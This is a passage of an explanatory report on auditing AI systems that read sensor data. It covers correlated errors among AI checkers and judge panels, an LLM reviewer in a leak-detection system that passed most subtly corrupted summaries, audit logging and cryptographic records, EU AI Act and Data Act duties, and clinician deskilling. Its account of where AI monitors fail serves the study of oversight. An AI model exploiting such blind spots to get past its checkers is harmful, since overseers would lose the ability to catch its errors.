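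The models did much worse when they had to find the cause themselves. They were right in 47% to 59% of incidents when they had the software's evidence without its conclusion, and in 5% to 41% when they had only the readings. The software was right in 90%. With only the readings, two models attributed almost every incident to the instrument. Larger models might do far better, as they did on the wearable data described earlier, but Klymenko did not test any.

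Qwen2.5-7B, the best of the four models, gave a different answer from the software on 98 incidents, and the software was wrong in nine of them. An operator who reviewed 98 incidents chosen at random would expect to find about ten of the software's 26 errors, so using the model to choose which incidents to review would have been no better than choosing them at random.

### Two systems with the same blind spots

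A better second model would catch more errors, but how many it leaves depends on whether it misses the same cases as the system it checks. Suppose that each system misses 5% of real events. If their misses are independent, both miss

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

If they miss exactly the same events, both miss 5%, and the second system adds nothing. For anything in between, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that takes the following form when both systems miss the same share p:

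both miss = p² + r × p(1 − p),

where r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones.

| Correlation r | Share that both miss | Missed by both in 10,000 real events |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 25 |
| 0.26 | 1.5% | about 150 |
| 0.36 | 2.0% | about 200 |
| 1 | 5% | 500 |

Even a modest correlation of 0.26 leaves six times as many undetected misses as independence would. Flagging everything that either system reports also adds each system's false alarms to the other's.

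The two middle values come from the study by Gorbett and colleagues. They had 15 language models judge whether statements were true, and used simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. The errors of two models from the same family had an average correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.26 for models from different families. But using models from different families did not consistently reduce the share of false statements that both accepted, which fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The share varied far more between individual pairs of models, from 0.5% to 29%. A buyer should therefore test how accurate a checker is before considering who made it.

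Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system and were told not to discuss the work with each other. The researchers ran each program on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program.

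Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. In two tests, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults the researchers found affected more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles.

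Knight and Leveson argued that the gain from using several versions of a program can be much smaller than multiplying their failure rates suggests. People find the same parts of a problem hard, even when they work separately. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that using several versions is pointless, and they warned that their result might not apply to other programs.

Language models have more in common than those students did, including much of their training data. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of tests, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On questions about Colombian law, models that were wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*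 (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right.

A larger panel does little to solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and found an average error correlation of 0.391. The correction for clustered checks described earlier also works for votes:

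9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

The nine models were thus equivalent to about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, so a person who skipped checking them would have accepted a wrong verdict about one time in eleven. People also disagree on many of the items, so some of these "errors" are debatable, but Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

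Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. Every model failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the share that would be expected from the correlations between pairs of models. A vote among them could be right on at most 94.8% of the problems, because a vote can only choose an answer that some model gave. The 5.2% estimate rests on 17 problems, so the exact figure is uncertain.

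AI models' errors may overlap more as the models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) report the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, and also found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. More capable models make fewer mistakes, so the number of shared mistakes can still fall, but the mistakes that remain are the ones a similar checker is most likely to miss.

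These studies used text, so their figures may not apply to sensor data, but noise in a heart trace still affects both algorithms that read it. Giving the second algorithm different evidence, such as the pulse at the wrist, is likely to make its errors more independent than buying it from a different company would. The test of capture-recapture on AI agents' actions also suggested this.

### The case for AI checkers

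One argument for using AI to check AI is scale. In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026), Emre Kazim argues that people cannot supervise systems that make millions of decisions a second. Kazim proposes that a separate AI monitor each system under rules that people set, record what it does, and refer serious problems to people. Kazim co-founded Holistic AI, which sells tools for governing AI, but the volume of data supports the point, since nobody can read seven million telescope alerts a night.

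Kazim also does not count periodic reviews and sample audits as real oversight of fast-changing systems. That is right if oversight means stopping a failure while it is happening. But auditing a random sample can measure how often the AI overseer is wrong, which its constant stream of alerts cannot show.

Software also does not tire in the eighth hour of a recording, and developers can rerun it on old cases after every change. An AI checker can point a person to evidence, such as the ten seconds of trace that seem to contradict a label. This is safer than letting it give a final verdict, because the person can look at the trace and see whether the objection is sound. However, it does not protect against events that the checker never points to.

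Mu and colleagues tested an AI checker of this kind in their leak-detection system. Before a crew digs, ordinary code applies six fixed tests to the evidence, such as whether a leak explains the readings much better than any other cause. A language model from DeepSeek then reviews a numerical summary. It can reject a decision to dig but cannot approve one that failed a fixed test, and the system treats an unreadable or missing answer as a rejection. A wrong rejection can therefore leave a real leak unrepaired.

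The model rejected all 16 summaries that the researchers had deliberately corrupted and none of 16 genuine ones. However, each corruption broke one of five rules written in the model's instructions, and a short program that applied those rules did just as well on corruptions of this kind. The researchers then prepared 64 summaries with subtler faults, such as probabilities that added up to more than one, and the model rejected at most two. After they added a clause asking it to check for any other inconsistency, it rejected 49, including all 48 with faulty arithmetic. It still accepted 15 of the 16 that directed the crew to search an empty area.

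### Who checks the checker?

If an AI needs a checker because it can be wrong, so does an AI that checks it. A third AI could check the second, but adding more systems does not by itself give anyone a reason to trust the last one.

Instruments have the same problem, and engineers solve it by checking them against something they can test directly. For example, they can test a flow meter by running water through it to fill a 100-litre tank. If the meter records 103 litres, it reads too high.

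People can often test a chain of AI systems in the same way, by checking its final output. Suppose one AI labels heart recordings, another checks the labels, and a third checks the second. After all three have finished, a cardiologist reads 300 randomly chosen recordings and finds every label correct. By the rule of three, at most about 1% of the final labels are likely to be wrong, however many AI systems were involved and however similar their errors. If the cardiologist finds errors, the chain has failed on those cases even if all three systems agreed.

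Another test, which needs no reference labels, is to check for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite statements, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. In the models' written answers, the test exposed between 30% and 78% of the false statements that two models both accepted. It cannot expose a model that is consistently wrong, because accepting the false statement and rejecting the true one involves no contradiction.

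Planted errors can test a checker on rare mistakes, but only on the kinds people thought to plant. The leak-detection model's drop from 16 out of 16 to almost none is an example of this limit.

If one AI system checks another, the checker also needs checking, and this regress does not end when people have nothing to compare the final output with. Nine other models may give the same grade as an AI that rates someone's heart health as a B, but no cardiologist can say what the correct grade was. If a particle detector's trigger has deleted the data from a particle crossing, adding another model cannot recover it.

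## What records and legal rights does an outside audit need?

Suppose a 70-year-old woman in Spain wears a heart patch for two weeks in March, and the report shows no atrial fibrillation. In December she has a stroke, and she asks an outside auditor whether the system missed something. A cardiologist could reread the recording if somebody kept it. The auditor would need several other records to find out why the system reported no atrial fibrillation.

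### Rebuilding one output

| Record | What the auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The readings, or a defined sample of them | Whether the rhythm was there |
| Time and calibration | Whether the clock was right and the sensor measured properly |
| Device and its software version | Whether a new sensor or an update changed the readings |
| Model version, thresholds and other settings | Whether the same readings would give the same output again |
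| Intermediate results, such as noise marks and scores | At which step the event disappeared |
| What the human reviewer saw and did | Whether a person had a chance to catch the error |

Auditors often lack the intermediate results they need to tell different faults apart. A filter may have marked the episode as noise, the model may have scored it at 0.48 when the threshold was 0.5, or a technician may have rejected a correct finding. The woman's report would be empty in each case, but the company would have to fix a different part of its service.

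An outside audit needs records of settings as much as records of software versions. An auditor who knew only the version number would not have seen the disabled analysis step in the Philips case.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an invented case in which an AI drafts doctors' notes and a hospital later notices delays in following up abnormal test results. Investigators need the model version, the instructions and settings in use at each visit, and the approvals that allowed more doctors to use the system. They also need to know how often doctors accepted a draft almost unchanged. In many organisations, these details are spread across suppliers' documents, configuration files and emails. Ojewale and colleagues propose a single dated record of approvals, exceptions and technical changes, and have published software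 for keeping one.

For a heart patch, the record of the human review should include which stretches of the trace the technician had on screen and for how long. If the record contains only the word "approved", the auditor can't distinguish a technician who misjudged an episode from one who never saw it.

With all these records, an auditor can run the model again, but the output may not match exactly. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a proposal for auditing groups of AI agents and robots, explains that computers round numbers as they add them, so the total can change if a server handling several requests at once adds them in a different order. As a result, a score close to a threshold could fall on the other side. Exact repetition requires the same model, the same random starting values and a server that does one job at a time. If the model runs on another company's servers, the auditor may only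 be able to repeat the request many times and report how often the result recurs.

### Reviewability

A connected home may involve a dozen organisations, compared with a few for a heart patch. Norval, Cobbe and Singh (2021), in *Towards an accountable Internet of Things*, argue that such systems need *reviewability*, meaning that the companies involved systematically record enough about a system's design, operation and management for others to assess it as a whole. Reviewability is similar to auditability, but focuses more on the people and organisations around the technology and less on the inner workings of any one model.

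Suppose a home system opens the windows on a freezing night because a faulty sensor reported 35°C. The sensor, the central hub, the weather service and the window motor come from four companies, and each company can see only its own part. Norval and colleagues propose recording what data passed from one system to the next, an approach they call *decision provenance*. An auditor could follow this record back from the motor to the sensor without reading any company's code.

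They would also have device makers record which systems their products exchange data with, how they chose to process the data, and how they designed, trained and tested any models. The records should be accurate, complete, relevant to the question at hand, and no more extensive than necessary. They should also be understandable to the people who will use them, so an engineer and a patient may need different versions.

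A company can also use good records to clear itself. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company does not have to pay for damage if it proves it was not responsible. But a company that expects its records to count against it has a reason to keep poor ones, so voluntary record-keeping is least reliable when auditors most need the records. Verma and colleagues list inadequate logging among the main obstacles to audits and note that the public rarely regards a company's internal audit as independent.

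Reviewability generally means recording information about the processing but not the personal data themselves. This protects people's privacy but limits what an auditor can conclude. Such records could show that version 4.2 of a model processed the woman's recording on 28 March and that no technician opened it, but not whether the recording contained atrial fibrillation.

### Detecting a changed reading

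The auditor also has to know that nobody altered the records after the stroke. The basic tool is a *hash function*, a calculation that turns any data into a short fingerprint. The same data always give the same fingerprint, and even a small change gives a different one. In a *hash chain*, each fingerprint also depends on the one before it.

A toy version, simple enough to work out by hand, starts with a fingerprint of 0. For each heart-rate reading, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the reading, and keeps the last three digits.

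| Original reading | Fingerprint | Reading after tampering | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 072 | 72 | 072 |
| 75 | 579 | 75 | 579 |
| 148 | 201 | 78 | 131 |
| 74 | 481 | 74 | 991 |

If someone changed the reading of 148 to 78 to hide a fast heartbeat, the chain would end in 991 instead of 481. An auditor who had received 481 in March would notice the change in December. The auditor would also notice if someone deleted the third reading, because the chain would then end in 127.

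With this toy calculation, a cheat could adjust other readings until the chain ended in 481 again. Cryptographers design real hash functions to make that impractical. SHA-256, a common one, has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints.

A company could still change a reading and recalculate every later fingerprint. A *digital signature* makes this harder. The device signs each fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. This gives little protection if the company that made the device kept a copy of the secret key. Sending the latest fingerprint to a hospital or regulator straight away is safer, because the company can't change a copy that someone else holds.

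Checking a chain requires going through all of it. A *Merkle tree* lets an auditor check one reading without seeing the others. With four readings, it works like this:

1. Calculate a fingerprint for each reading: A, B, C and D.
2. Combine A and B into the fingerprint AB, and C and D into CD.
3. Combine AB and CD into a single fingerprint, the *root*, and give it to an outsider.

To check the third reading, the auditor needs only that reading and the fingerprints D and AB. The auditor calculates C from the reading, CD from C and D, and the root from AB and CD, then compares the result with the root the outsider holds. A two-week recording contains 1,209,600 one-second pieces, but checking one of them takes only 21 other fingerprints. A heart rate is easy to guess from its fingerprint by trying every plausible value, so the device should add a random number to each piece before calculating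 the fingerprint.

Merkle trees can also make random checks harder to manipulate. Each month, a company could build a tree from all its recordings and reports and deposit the root with a regulator. An auditor would draw 300 cases at random only after the deposit, when the company could no longer swap a bad case for a good one. The company could still have left some recordings out of the tree, so the auditor should also compare the number of entries with the number of patches patients returned.

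In Audita, every command between machines carries its author's signature and the fingerprints of the messages that led to it. A forged command fails the signature check, and a deleted one leaves a gap because later messages still refer to it.

**A signature shows that nobody altered a reading after the device signed it, but the reading itself may be wrong.** If the woman's electrode had come loose, the patch would have signed a flat line, and every check would have succeeded. The checks would also succeed if the device's clock was wrong, or if software altered the readings before they reached the part of the device that signs them. Du and Chen acknowledge that an insider with a valid key can sign harmful content and that it will pass as authentic. The record would still show whose key was used, which identifies the signer unless the key was stolen.

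### Proving what a model calculated

An auditor who has the readings, the model and its settings can rerun the calculation. But companies often refuse to hand over their models, and patients may not want to share their recordings. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret parts.

The company first deposits a fingerprint of its model. When the model processes a recording, additional software produces a proof, a file that anyone with the right program can check. It would be practically impossible for the company to produce a valid proof if it had used a different model or recording, or had changed the answer. The auditor in the woman's case could confirm that the model fingerprinted in January found no atrial fibrillation in the recording signed in March, and so that the company hadn't substituted a cheaper model and nobody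 had edited the finding later.

Checking a proof is usually quick, but producing one can take thousands of times as much computing as running the model, though the factor varies widely between models and methods. If a model processes a recording in one minute, a proof that takes 1,000 times as long needs almost 17 hours. Developers usually also have to convert the model's decimals into whole numbers, which can slightly change its outputs. A company could reduce the computing by producing proofs only for cases that an auditor picks at random, if it had already deposited fingerprints of the model, recordings and reports.

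Proofs are most useful when secrecy is the obstacle to an audit. They don't measure accuracy, so a model that misses half of all abnormal heart rhythms can still have a valid proof for every output.

### How long to keep the readings

A fingerprint can't replace the readings, because if the company deletes the recording, the auditor can use the fingerprint to recognise a copy but not to recreate the original.

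For a heart patch, storage is cheap. At 300 readings a second and two bytes per reading, a two-week recording takes up

300 × 86,400 × 14 × 2 ≈ 726 million bytes, or about 0.73 gigabytes.

A million recordings need about 730 terabytes of storage. At two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping them would cost about $174,000 a year, or 17 cents per patient. Backups would add to this and compression would reduce it. A company that deletes such recordings after a few months can't plausibly blame the price of storage. This argument doesn't apply to small watches, which also have to save battery, or to particle detectors, whose triggers delete most data immediately.

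Privacy is a better reason to delete sensor records. Two weeks of heartbeat data can reveal a lot about a person's health and habits, and a company that keeps the data risks having it stolen. The GDPR requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. People can also demand deletion in some circumstances.

One compromise is to keep every recording for a limited time and a random sample for longer, with names removed and access strictly limited. A 1% sample of a million recordings needs only about 7 terabytes. If experts read all 10,000 and found no misses, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 3 missed cases per 10,000 recordings. The sample must include recordings that the system did not flag, because any misses are among those.

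But a random 1% sample would probably not include the woman's recording. Individual patients need the full recording to be kept for as long as they might reasonably question the result, or they need a copy of their own.

The company can also delete a recording without breaking the Merkle tree. If it erases the recording and the random numbers added to it but keeps the fingerprints, auditors can still check the other recordings against the root. They would see that something had been there, but nobody could check that patient's report again.

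### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has its strictest rules for *high-risk* AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product that needs an independent safety assessment, as many medical devices do, or because it has a use listed in the Act, such as identifying people remotely by their faces. Under the Act, the *provider* develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name, while the *deployer* uses it professionally. For the heart patch, the provider might be the manufacturer and the deployer a hospital.

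| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | People can understand, monitor, override and stop the system |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, give oversight to competent people with authority, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

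None of these four articles applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the special list and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Du and Chen's statement that the recording obligation is already in force is therefore premature.

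The delay was partly due to late technical standards. Companies that follow an official EU standard can presume that they comply with the part of the law it covers. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Manufacturers therefore have no such standard yet for what a heart monitor's log should contain.

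The EU AI Act gives manufacturers a lot of freedom over what to log. The current text of *Article 12*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs of events that help to identify risks and major changes to the system, and to monitor it in use. It does not require manufacturers of heart monitors to keep the readings, the intermediate scores or a record of what the technician saw on screen.

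Article 12 sets detailed minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. The log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the people who verified the result, and the input data for which the search led to a match. An auditor can use these records to investigate false alarms. If the system failed to recognise someone who was in the database, the auditor could not discover the miss from the minimum log, because it would not contain that person's image.

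Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly and decide not to use it. They must also be made aware of automation bias, though the experiments on reviewers give little reason to think awareness alone is enough. For remote biometric identification, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

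*Human oversight of AI systems*, a Polish legal commentary from In Principle, concludes that deployers must use the oversight that providers make possible. It notes that no article expressly orders them to, but they have to follow the provider's instructions, which must describe the oversight measures. Lawyers can disagree about this, but the commentary's reading is more sensible, since the provider's work would otherwise be pointless. Even so, a hospital could comply with this duty without recording what its reviewers saw.

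The six-month minimum is short for harm that appears late. If the woman had worn her patch in March 2029, after the rules apply, the company could delete the logs in early October, two months before her stroke. Another law might require it to keep them longer, and data protection law might require it to delete them sooner. The company must keep technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the product goes on sale, so the auditor might find out how the company designed the model but not what the model did with this recording.

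Many sensor systems fall partly or entirely outside these rules:

- A system already on sale when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
- An AI component whose provider intends it only to improve efficiency or convenience does not count as a safety component. A vibration monitor sold to reduce repair costs might therefore need no log, even if a missed fault could injure someone.
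- Machinery now has a separate law. The European Commission has to add requirements that reflect Articles 12, 14 and 19, among others, and they are to apply by 2 August 2028. The instruction does not mention Article 26, which contains the deployer's duties.
- The Commission can limit some of the AI Act's duties for other products, including medical devices, where existing product law gives equal protection.
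- AI built and used only for scientific research is exempt, which would cover a trigger at a particle detector.

### What the EU Data Act makes available

The woman may find it easier to get the readings themselves. The European Parliament and Council's *Data Act* (2023) gives users of connected products a right to the data their use generates. It covers home appliances, vehicles, industrial machines and medical devices, whether or not they contain AI. Most of the Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025, and products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must be designed to make their data easily accessible.

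If users cannot get the data directly from the product, the company that holds the data must give it to them free of charge, without undue delay and in the same quality that the company has. The company must also include the information needed to interpret the data, such as timestamps. Users can ask the company to send the data to someone else, and they may use it for any lawful purpose, including an independent audit, except developing a competing product.

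The law's main weakness for auditors is its treatment of *inferred data*. According to its introductory notes, which guide its interpretation, the law covers raw readings and readings that a company has processed just enough to make them usable, such as a temperature or a speed. It does not cover information that a company derives with complex proprietary algorithms, unless the user and the company agree otherwise.

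| Data | Covered by the Data Act? |
|---|---|
| Voltages recorded by a heart patch | Yes, if the company can readily obtain them |
| Heart rate averaged over each minute | Probably, though a company might argue that its algorithm inferred it |
| "Atrial fibrillation" label | Probably not |
| Stage of sleep calculated from movement and pulse | Probably not |

The law may therefore entitle a checker to the readings but not the output. The GDPR can give access to some outputs, because people have a right to copies of their personal data, and a diagnosis linked to a named patient is personal data. The Data Act leaves that right intact. The fault scores behind a machine's maintenance warnings are normally not personal data, so a factory that wants them would need a contract that gives it access.

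The right to readings also depends on whether they were stored. The Data Act does not require a manufacturer to keep everything a sensor records, and it excludes data that a product is not designed to store or send beyond the component that generates them. If a watch calculates an average pulse and immediately discards the optical signal, its owner has no right to that signal. Before a sale, the seller must tell the buyer what data the product can generate, whether it can store them and, where applicable, for how long. A hospital can use this information to choose a product that keeps the data an auditor would need.

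Companies can also withhold trade secrets if the user does not agree to reasonable confidentiality measures. In exceptional cases, they can refuse outright if serious economic damage is highly likely. They must justify either decision in writing and inform the authorities, and the user can complain or go to court. An auditor might win such a challenge, but only after a long delay.

These rules could change. In October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on a package of data laws. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the package would amend the GDPR and the Data Act, and that the European Parliament will probably not settle its position until February 2027. The existing rights remain in force until the Council and Parliament agree.

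### From one patient to an error rate

The Data Act and the GDPR help a person investigate their own case. Measuring how often a heart monitor misses an abnormal rhythm requires a random sample of all users' recordings, and neither law gives an independent researcher a general right to such a sample.

Researchers could ask patients to request their recordings and share them. But people who suspect an error would be more likely to take part than people who feel well, and patients who died could not volunteer. The estimated error rate might therefore be far too high or too low. Authorities are in a stronger position because the AI Act will let them demand a provider's logs. But if the logs contain no readings, authorities still can't tell whether a report of "no atrial fibrillation" was right.

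Hospitals can close much of this gap through the purchase contract. It could require the company to keep full recordings for two years, log what technicians see, and deposit a monthly root with the hospital. It could also let independent cardiologists read a random sample each year, with safeguards for patients' privacy. Someone who buys a single watch can't negotiate such terms and depends on what the manufacturer decided to keep.

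## Does more data make people more dependent on systems they cannot audit?

A hospital with the right to have a random sample of recordings read still needs cardiologists to read them, and the number of cardiologists may not grow as fast as the data. The usual claim about dependence starts from this mismatch. As data pile up, people check a smaller part of them and have to take the rest on trust. In its simplest form,

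share reviewed = review capacity ÷ volume.

Suppose that a hospital's cardiologists can check 100,000 outputs a year, that its monitors produce a million, and that the volume grows by 30% a year. The share reviewed then halves every

ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years.

The table assumes fixed capacity and a constant 0.1% error rate. Hiring slows the decline but may not stop it. If capacity grows by 10% a year, the share still halves about every four years.

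| Year | Outputs | Share people can check | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 million | 10% | 1,000 | 900 |
| 5 | 3.7 million | 2.7% | 3,700 | 3,600 |
| 10 | 13.8 million | 0.7% | 13,800 | 13,700 |

The falling share does not in itself make the system harder to audit. If the cardiologists choose their 100,000 outputs at random, they can measure the error rate to within about 0.02 percentage points in every row, because the size of the archive hardly affects the precision. The 0.7% therefore does not mean that nobody knows how well the system works. A larger archive also contains more examples of rare rhythms to use as test cases.

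### What gets worse as the volume grows

The claim is stronger for individual patients. In year 10, the hospital knows its error rate as accurately as it did at the start, but about 13,700 wrong outputs go unchecked, up from 900.

Growth also tends to bring variety. If the hospital group uses 20 types of device at ten sites and goes through 12 software versions, there are 2,400 combinations. Checking 300 outputs from each would take 720,000 checks, seven times the cardiologists' capacity. If all 300 were correct, that would be enough to put an upper limit of 1% on the estimated error rate for that combination. The cardiologists can pool similar combinations, but they may then miss a fault that affects only one of them. Frequent updates also leave fewer checks for each version. With a new version every month, each gets about 8,300 of the year's checks, which raises its margin of error from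 0.02 to 0.07 percentage points.

As the volume of data grows, rare faults occur more often but don't become easier to find. A fault that affects one output in a million will occur about once in year 1 and 14 times in year 10, but the chance of it appearing in the sample is about 10% in both years.

The most serious change is that people could do a smaller share of the work themselves if the system stopped. The share of recordings they can check is roughly the share they could read without the AI, though this is probably an overestimate, because reading a recording from scratch takes longer than checking a label. In the first year, the cardiologists could perhaps read the most urgent tenth of the recordings by hand. By year 10 they could read fewer than one in a hundred. Reviewing a random sample can measure the system's errors without a full review, but it would not supply the people needed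 to read the recordings if the system stopped.

### Bainbridge's argument about automation

Even if the hospital kept enough cardiologists, they might no longer be good at the work. Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation*, writing mainly about industrial plants. Designers who consider the operator unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

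Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge writes that a formerly experienced operator who has only watched the process for years may have become an inexperienced one. People also usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal. They need to know what the process has been doing, too. Bainbridge notes that manual operators may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, but there is no time for this in an emergency.

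Monitoring an automated system is also hard, because a person often cannot keep up with the computer and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge also saw that the first generation can hide the problem, because former manual operators bring skills to the control room that their successors never had a chance to learn. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises the same concern about people who use AI agents from the start of their careers and may never learn enough to step in. A cardiologist who trained on thousands of complete recordings is much better able to question an AI's label than one who has mostly seen the strips that an AI selected.

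Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or having them practice on a simulator, though simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults. The most successful automatic systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may therefore require the greatest investment in training.

### The colonoscopy study and its critics

The best-known medical evidence for this kind of loss is a Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), of doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. It switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

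The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The nineteen doctors who performed them had an average of almost 28 years of experience.

| Examinations without AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| With at least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |

The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% range from 1.6 to 10.5. It remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

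It is unclear whether the doctors had lost skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that people with so much experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase in examinations mainly to the suspension of Poland's national screening programme, which left the centres with more room for patients on the waiting list. The doctors' workload may therefore have grown less than the number of examinations, but the mix of patients could have changed in ways that the adjustment did not account for.

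In the same three months, doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, which was no better, and possibly worse, than their earlier rate without it. Loss of skill could explain that, but so could anything that affected all examinations, such as haste or healthier patients. In a reply to letters, three of the researchers called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

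A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. It followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 matched patients. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas maintained a higher detection rate, and the others showed no significant change. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), the researchers included developers of the AI system. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers say that the methods used in studies of lost skill differ too much to allow definitive conclusions.

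In both studies, the doctors did about half of their examinations without AI, so neither study shows what happens to doctors who use it every time. That case matters most for whether doctors can work without AI when they have to.

Aviation has a longer record with automation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises research showing that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Checking an AI's output draws mostly on the abilities that weaken.

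### Why a better checker can leave weaker people

This can happen even when managers are not careless. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) model an organisation in which people and an automated checker both look for errors. Practice costs money, and a skilled person catches fewer extra errors when a better checker is working. An organisation that weighs these costs and benefits will therefore cut back on practice as its checker improves.

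| Share of errors detected | Least informative checker | Most informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| While the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| When the checker first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

These figures come from an invented example, so they show that the reasoning is consistent, not that real organisations behave this way. In the example, the gap shrinks to 6 percentage points within ten periods, because retraining starts at once. But retraining does nothing for the patients or passengers who need help in the meantime. Gan and Gan calculate how much spare skill would bridge the delay. If a team loses 10% of its ability each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, the team must start with

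1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.37

times the ability it needs. An organisation that wants people to catch at least half of all errors during any failure would pay about 15% more with the best checker, and nothing extra with the weaker ones, because it would have kept up enough practice anyway.

In some industries, regulators make this decision instead of managers. Gan and Gan describe American rules under which a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence, and an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. These rules require a set amount of practice, which is easier to measure than the ability to find an error unaided. Even so, government auditors found in 2016 that the US aviation regulator was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots flew manually.

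*AI Debris* (2026) warns that organisations often expect their old abilities to return when they remove an AI system, but then find they are short of skilled staff and of the unwritten knowledge those people had.

### Intelligence that no human hand has touched

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the American government and armed forces, has all of these problems on a large scale. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Frank Whitworth, then its director, said that the agency stored more than 290 petabytes of data in one company's cloud and that its AI produced millions of detections a day. A detection is a model output indicating that an image shows a particular object, such as a vehicle. Checking one million detections at ten seconds each would take about 2,800 hours, a full day's work for about 350 people.

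Freedberg (2025) reported in Breaking Defense in June 2025 that the NGA had begun to put a standard label, "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), on intelligence products made by AI. Whitworth explained that such a product "has not been touched by human hands" and that commanders and the president need to know this. The label is accurate and useful, but it shows only that nobody checked the product. To decide how far to rely on it, a commander would also need to know how often such products are wrong, and in what conditions.

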